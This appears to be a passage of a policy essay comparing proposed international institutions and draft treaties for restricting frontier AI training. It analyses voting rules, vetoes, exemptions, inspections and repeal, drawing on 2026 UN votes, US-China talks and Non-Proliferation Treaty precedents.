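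China has also created its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes an independent body that would promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. The announcement includes no voting rules or powers of inspection or punishment. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) reports that when China first proposed the organisation in 2025, its officials stressed sovereignty and the equality of members, and said each country could develop AI to suit its own circumstances. An organisation built on that principle would have trouble ordering a member to stop a training run.

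Russia joined WAICO but is wary of international control. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council that governments should decide on controls nationally and that any dialogue should rest on consensus, according to 尚 and 谭's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). At the same meeting, France urged governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, while Britain wanted stronger regulation. Britain also promised to put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

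The proposal closest to an AI authority comes from smaller countries. Twenty countries and the European Union have signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal for human control of AI that Finland and Norway published on 21 September. It asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. It proposes no ban and no penalties, and it leaves the voting rules open. The published list of signatories includes the Netherlands, whose chipmaking machines would give it real influence over a ban, but none of the permanent five. Kazakhstan signed the call and is also a founding member of WAICO, so at least one government does not see the two projects as rivals.

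The United States has been more willing to talk to China alone. Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September with AI on the agenda, and Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The next day the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November. Either government can block an agreement in a two-party dialogue, so each has in practice the same protection that Scher and colleagues would give it in their council.

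### The committee vote of November 2026

In late November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which is based on a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42. Brazil, China and India voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly was to consider the text in December.

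Some of the 57 do oppose international control of AI, but their votes on this draft don't show that, because it dealt with the scientific panel, a global dialogue and access to AI for poorer countries. It left out military uses and created no authority with enforcement powers. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the text tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed it. Norway also voted no, two months after helping to launch the call for a new international institution, which Australia and Canada had also signed.

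The vote is more useful as evidence about majorities. In 1946 the United States could propose punishment by majority vote because it expected to be in the majority. Eighty years later it lost one vote on AI by 117 to two and another by 79 to 57. Neither loss involved an accusation, and many of the same governments have voted with the United States against Russia over Ukraine. Still, an American official looking at those results might estimate a higher *p* than Baruch would have. China was on the winning side both times, which may lower its estimate somewhat, though a council full of American allies would be less friendly to it.

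### Objecting to the vote or to the authority

The two kinds of objection differ in whether a veto would resolve them. Kratsios opposed global control in a speech in the Security Council, where the United States already has a veto, so a better voting rule would not satisfy his objection. A veto would address Lovelace's worry about authoritarian influence, because the United States could stop anything that China or Russia managed to push through.

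| Government | Objection to any authority | Objection that a voting rule might meet |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: wants national regulation and no global control | Fear that authoritarian governments would influence the body |
| China | None to a global system in general; no position on a ban | Wants governance based on consensus |
| Russia | Fairly strong: wants controls set nationally | Wants any dialogue to work by consensus |
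| France | None: wants common rules within the UN | None stated |
| Finland, Norway and the other signatories | None: want governments to explore a new institution | None stated |

China's position is the hardest to interpret. China risks little by supporting a global system while the United States is certain to refuse one, and it has not had to say whether it would let foreign inspectors into a military data centre. Its support might disappear if the United States agreed to join. It might also be sincere but conditional on a veto, as the Soviet position on inspections appeared to be by December 1946.

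American policy currently treats leadership in AI as something to protect, and the model can include this as an extra loss from joining. If giving up advanced AI is a loss of 9 for the United States, an authority without vetoes is worth at most 8 − 9, or −1, and one with vetoes is worth 4 − 9, or −5. The United States refuses both, so the council's voting rules don't affect its decision. If the loss is only 5, the authority with vetoes is still worth less than nothing, at −1, while the one without them is worth 3 − 12*p*. The United States would then join only a body without vetoes, and only if *p* were below one quarter. It would refuse a body with vetoes because China would have one too, and would be left too free for the sacrifice to be worthwhile.

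Fear of superintelligence would also make joining more valuable. Suppose the American government believed that a Chinese project could kill everyone, and so valued restraining it at 20 instead of 10, and no longer counted giving up its own project as a loss. Joining without vetoes would then be worth 16 − 12*p*, which is positive even if wrongful enforcement is certain. The government would still prefer a veto if *p* were above two thirds, but it would no longer stay out for lack of one.

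## Who could grant exemptions or lift the ban?

A government that gives up its most advanced AI work will want to know who could later let a rival resume. A veto over exemptions or looser thresholds is useful to honest members because it lets them block such a decision. China, for example, could stop the United States from training AI systems that everyone else has renounced. A veto over inspections, by contrast, could let China hide a forbidden data centre.

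Vetoes don't prevent exemptions if the veto holders make a deal. Suppose the United States wants a large model for code-breaking and China wants one for missile defence. Each would probably veto the other's request if it came alone, but they could approve both together and leave the ban in force for everyone else. Such a deal is unlikely at first because the two countries distrust each other, but it would become easier as relations improved.

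### Permission by ten votes

The September 2025 draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies allows an exemption only if the Director-General judges it safe and two-thirds of the executive council (ten of its fifteen members) vote for it. An exemption can allow training above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or give smaller reported runs a presumption of approval.

The draft lets an applicant vote on its own request, so the United States would need the votes of nine other governments to exempt an American project. China and Russia could block the exemption if four elected members joined them. The five permanent members would need the votes of five elected members to exempt one of their own, but the ten elected members could exempt Brazil even if all five permanent members objected. A few states would therefore find it hard to reserve advanced AI for themselves.

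The Director-General's judgement is a limited check on exemptions, because recalling a Director-General also takes two-thirds of the council. Ten governments that want an exemption could therefore replace a Director-General who refuses to call it safe, although the other five would see them do it.

Governments could also avoid the two-thirds rule by raising the general threshold, which takes a proposal from the Director-General and a simple majority of those voting. At a full meeting, eight governments could therefore raise the threshold for the whole world, while exempting a single medical project would take ten votes. If large training runs might kill everyone, a decision that permits more of them should need more votes, not fewer. One argument for the lower requirement is that a government voting for a higher general threshold gives its rivals the same freedom, and so has less reason to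 vote selfishly. The draft requires an amendment for "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose. This would presumably prevent governments from raising the threshold to 10^30 FLOP by simple majority, but it is much less clear whether it would prevent them from raising it to 10^25.

A state might also avoid the two-thirds requirement after a violation. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, but the run may resume with the agency's approval, and that clause doesn't mention a two-thirds majority. A lawyer could argue that a simple majority, or even the agency's staff, can approve the rest of a run that began illegally.

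The agency has thirty days to review a reported run below the main threshold, but it can extend the review any number of times. A state can appeal to the Director-General or the council if the delay is excessive. In practice the staff would decide most cases, and no government could stop a run alone. Staff who failed to answer in time could still order a pause later if they saw worrying capabilities.

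### Permission from two governments

In the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body grants exemptions that the Director-General deems safe, and either the United States or China can veto them. An exempted American project could go ahead unless China vetoed it. The draft sets no waiting period, so a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, which takes about two days to reach 10^24 FLOP, could finish a run before China had decided whether to object.

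A separate rule requires both American and Chinese inspectors to be at the site and approve in writing every run above 10^22 FLOP, in any member country. Read literally, this includes runs with a carve-out. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes, and the draft sets no deadline, requires no explanation and provides no appeal procedure. A carve-out can create a presumption that the technical body will approve a run, but this may achieve little if the inspectors still have to sign.

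The inspectors would have to sign off on many training runs, because the same 10,000 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 34 minutes, and Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen chips could do it in about a week. Even a Brazilian university training a modest medical model might need both inspectors' signatures. The American and Chinese governments would have a reason to be fair to each other, because if the American inspector refused Chinese runs without good reason, the Chinese inspector could refuse American ones. Brazil could not respond this way, because no one would need its signature.

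The technical body also keeps a list of permitted training techniques, and runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only these. A new method is therefore illegal for such runs until the staff add it to the list. Either power can veto additions and removals. If the staff found that a listed method made small models dangerously capable and tried to remove it, a government whose companies used the method could keep it on the list. A veto over lowering the training threshold would have the same effect.

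The two powers would also control who could build a chip industry, because transfers of machines for making AI chips need the council's consensus, even between members. The council may also cap the total production of AI chips. Under the September draft, the agency would decide on transfers instead, weighing the risk that the buyer would divert the machines or leave the treaty.

| Decision | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
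|---|---|---|
| Carve-out above 10^24 FLOP | Director-General deems it safe and ten of 15 members vote for it | Director-General deems it safe and neither power vetoes it |
| Run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Agency approves it, or lets 30 days pass without extending its review | American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing |
| New training technique | No list of permitted techniques, but limits on research | Technical body lists it and neither power vetoes it |
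| Higher general threshold | Director-General proposes it and a majority of those voting agree | Technical body adopts it and neither power vetoes it |
| Repeal of the ban | No party objects | The United States and China agree |

The United States and China could together exempt themselves or anyone else, and no other government could stop them. They would need the Director-General's cooperation, but they choose the Director-General and can agree to recall that person. They could also rewrite the carve-out clause.

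### Ending the ban

Both drafts have unlimited duration, and neither has a clause on lifting the ban, so repeal would require an amendment. Under the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft, a third of the parties must support an amendment before the rest formally consider it, and then one objection defeats it. If 190 states had joined and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting repeal, the chance that all of them would accept would be only about 15 per cent. Formal repeal would be nearly impossible, but the council could fairly easily weaken the ban by raising the training threshold step by step until the ban meant very little.

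The draft by Scher and colleagues makes repeal simple, because the two founders can amend it alone. The accompanying paper suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Lifting the restrictions would also require an established consensus on methods, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

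These conditions are not in the treaty text, so they would not bind the two governments. The paper names nobody to judge whether the world has met them. It also says leaders may have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government might therefore vote to lift the ban because it thought the ban was failing, even if superintelligence was as dangerous as before.

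### An exemption that nobody votes on

The Non-Proliferation Treaty grants its main exemption by defining nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify, and no later test can add a sixth. Each of the five can also block an amendment to the treaty.

Other parties must accept IAEA safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections, on all their nuclear material. The five need not accept any, as the Arms Control Association explains, though all have made "voluntary offers" to open some civilian sites. Each decides which facilities to offer, and the IAEA chooses which of those to safeguard. The United States leaves out sites of direct national security significance and can remove a site from its list at any time. The list has included more than 250 facilities licensed by the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, but the IAEA has inspected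 only twelve of them since 1980.

Hiroshima for Global Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, lists ten facilities that were under safeguards in the five states in 2022: three each in France and Britain, two in China, and one each in Russia and the United States. The IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities worldwide. For 2024, the agency concluded that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

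The IAEA Board has little to enforce against the United States, whose safeguards agreement gives it the right to take uranium out of safeguards. Changing the Board's voting rules would not remove that right. Brazil, by contrast, would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it secretly moved safeguarded uranium into a weapons programme.

The case for exempting the five is that they already had nuclear weapons, and none would have joined a treaty that required it to give them up first. Inspectors mainly check whether a state is turning civilian material into bombs, which matters less in a country that may lawfully make them. The voluntary offers also helped to recruit other states. According to *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, by the British nuclear regulator ONR, they addressed a fear that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. The NRC likewise describes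 the American offer as encouragement for other states to sign. The treaty now has 191 parties, and only nine states have nuclear weapons.

The exemption was supposed to be temporary, but the five exempt states promised only to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, with no deadline and no inspectors. *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. In the same report, Seth Shelden of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accuses the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies of frustrating disarmament while most countries work for it in good faith. Hiroshima for Global Peace presents the voluntary offers as a response to criticism that the treaty discriminates.

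The treaty's review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, so the exemption alone does not explain the failure. But the resentment persists. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still described divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

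The defence applies poorly to AI because no state has superintelligence to give up. The world has also lived with five lawful nuclear arsenals for decades, whereas the drafters believe one superintelligence could kill everyone.

Still, the drafts contain a milder privilege of the same kind. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Their owners could keep using them under supervision, but a newcomer could not train an equivalent without an exemption. The advantage is smaller because some of these models can be downloaded by anyone. Data centres that are sensitive for national security would also get lighter inspections, which the draft's commentary concedes other states may find unfair. However, the owner would not decide alone which sites qualify, whereas the United States does so for its nuclear facilities.

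### One permitted developer

Giving advanced AI to a shared institution could also stop individual states from reserving it for themselves. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making one body the only lawful developer of advanced AI. Everyone else would have to keep training runs below a threshold, for which they suggest 10^24 FLOP, and member governments would require cloud-computing companies to block larger runs.

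MAGIC would start with models about as capable as those of 2023 and look for safer designs. If it could prove a system safe, it would slowly build more capable ones. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for new evidence. All members would share the benefits, such as medical discoveries, but access to the most advanced research would be more limited to reduce the risk of leaks.

The proposal gives no voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues say they address neither the ban's political feasibility nor the rules needed to enforce it. They suggest choosing researchers for expertise, security and international representation, but they don't specify which governments would decide whether a system was safe enough to expand. The later paper *Taking control* (2023) promises "democratic oversight", with innovation going ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe. That leaves open what happens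 if the leaders disagree with the experts, or with each other.

The missing voting rule matters more for MAGIC than for an ordinary ban, because MAGIC would be permanently exempt. On a fifteen-member board, a simple majority could order it to build a more powerful system even if seven members objected. If the United States and China controlled it by consensus, they could jointly run the only advanced AI project in the world. Broad membership would not prevent that if most members had no vote on the research.

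### A high quota for permission and a low one for inspection

An authority could require many votes to permit a project and few to order an inspection, because wrongly permitting a project is harder to undo and does far more damage than a needless inspection. A council that wrongly refuses a safe project can approve it the next year, but if it approves a dangerous one, somebody may copy the finished model before anyone can stop it.

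Suppose each member of a fifteen-seat council judges a proposed project independently, with an 80 per cent chance of supporting a safe project and a 40 per cent chance of supporting a dangerous one.

| Votes needed | Chance of approving a safe project | Chance of approving a dangerous project |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 99.6% | 21% |
| 10 of 15 | 94% | 3.4% |
| 12 of 15 | 65% | 0.2% |
| 15 of 15 | 3.5% | About one in a million |
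| 2 of 2 | 64% | 16% |

With these numbers, a council that needs ten votes out of fifteen approves more safe projects and fewer dangerous ones than two governments that must both agree. The United States and China might judge AI projects better than most governments, but each would have to support dangerous projects only about 18 per cent of the time to match the council's 3.4 per cent approval rate for them. The council's advantage shrinks if its members copy each other. If every elected member followed either Washington or Beijing, the fifteen votes might reflect the judgment of only two governments.

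If the evidence about a suspected data centre has a 40 per cent chance of persuading each member, an inspection that needs eight votes would go ahead 21 per cent of the time, and one that needs five would go ahead 78 per cent of the time. With a quota of five, the United States could get an inspection in China with the support of four partners. China would need three partners to block an American exemption if exemptions required twelve votes. Five hostile governments could abuse the low quota for inspections, so the drafts' annual cap on challenge inspections would still be useful.

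A two-member council could also split its rules by requiring both votes for permission and one for inspection.

The split would work only if every way of loosening the ban needed the high quota, including raising thresholds, adding techniques, reclassifying research and resuming a halted run. Otherwise governments would use whichever procedure needed the fewest votes, as they could under the September draft.

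The objection to a high quota is that it might make the ban impossible to lift, even after superintelligence became safe. Scher and colleagues note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has never been amended, and neither has the Outer Space Treaty. Those cases show that strict amendment rules can prevent changes to a treaty, though they don't show that most parties wanted any.

In the example, the objection holds for unanimity but is too strong for a quota of twelve votes. If members judge the evidence afresh each time, a safe project has a 65 per cent chance of approval in a single vote and about a 96 per cent chance over three votes. The chance of approving a dangerous project at least once rises only to about 0.6 per cent. A quota of twelve would therefore usually delay a safe project rather than block it permanently.

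That result depends on members being willing to change their minds. Four governments that benefited from the ban could block every request at a quota of twelve. They might own valuable older models, or prefer that the United States and China remain unable to build new ones. A treaty could lower the quota from twelve to ten if an independent scientific panel found, at two successive three-year reviews, that the conditions for lifting the ban had been met. Governments would then fight over who sat on the panel, but they would also have to argue about the evidence.

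An expiry date would remove the risk of a permanent ban, but the ban would then end unless members voted to renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required a conference after 25 years to decide how long it should continue, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. If renewing an AI ban took twelve of fifteen votes, four governments that wanted to race to develop AI could end the ban by withholding theirs. Regular votes on whether to lift the ban would be safer, because it would stay in force if a vote failed.

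The possibility of withdrawal also limits how high a quota can usefully be. If the United States became convinced it could build superintelligence safely, but four governments kept refusing permission, it might leave the treaty. Its data centres would then be outside the inspection system unless the remaining members could enforce the draft's exit terms. States that still wanted controls could negotiate a replacement, as governments did when the World Trade Organization succeeded the 1947 trade agreement, but the United States would be free to build while they negotiated.
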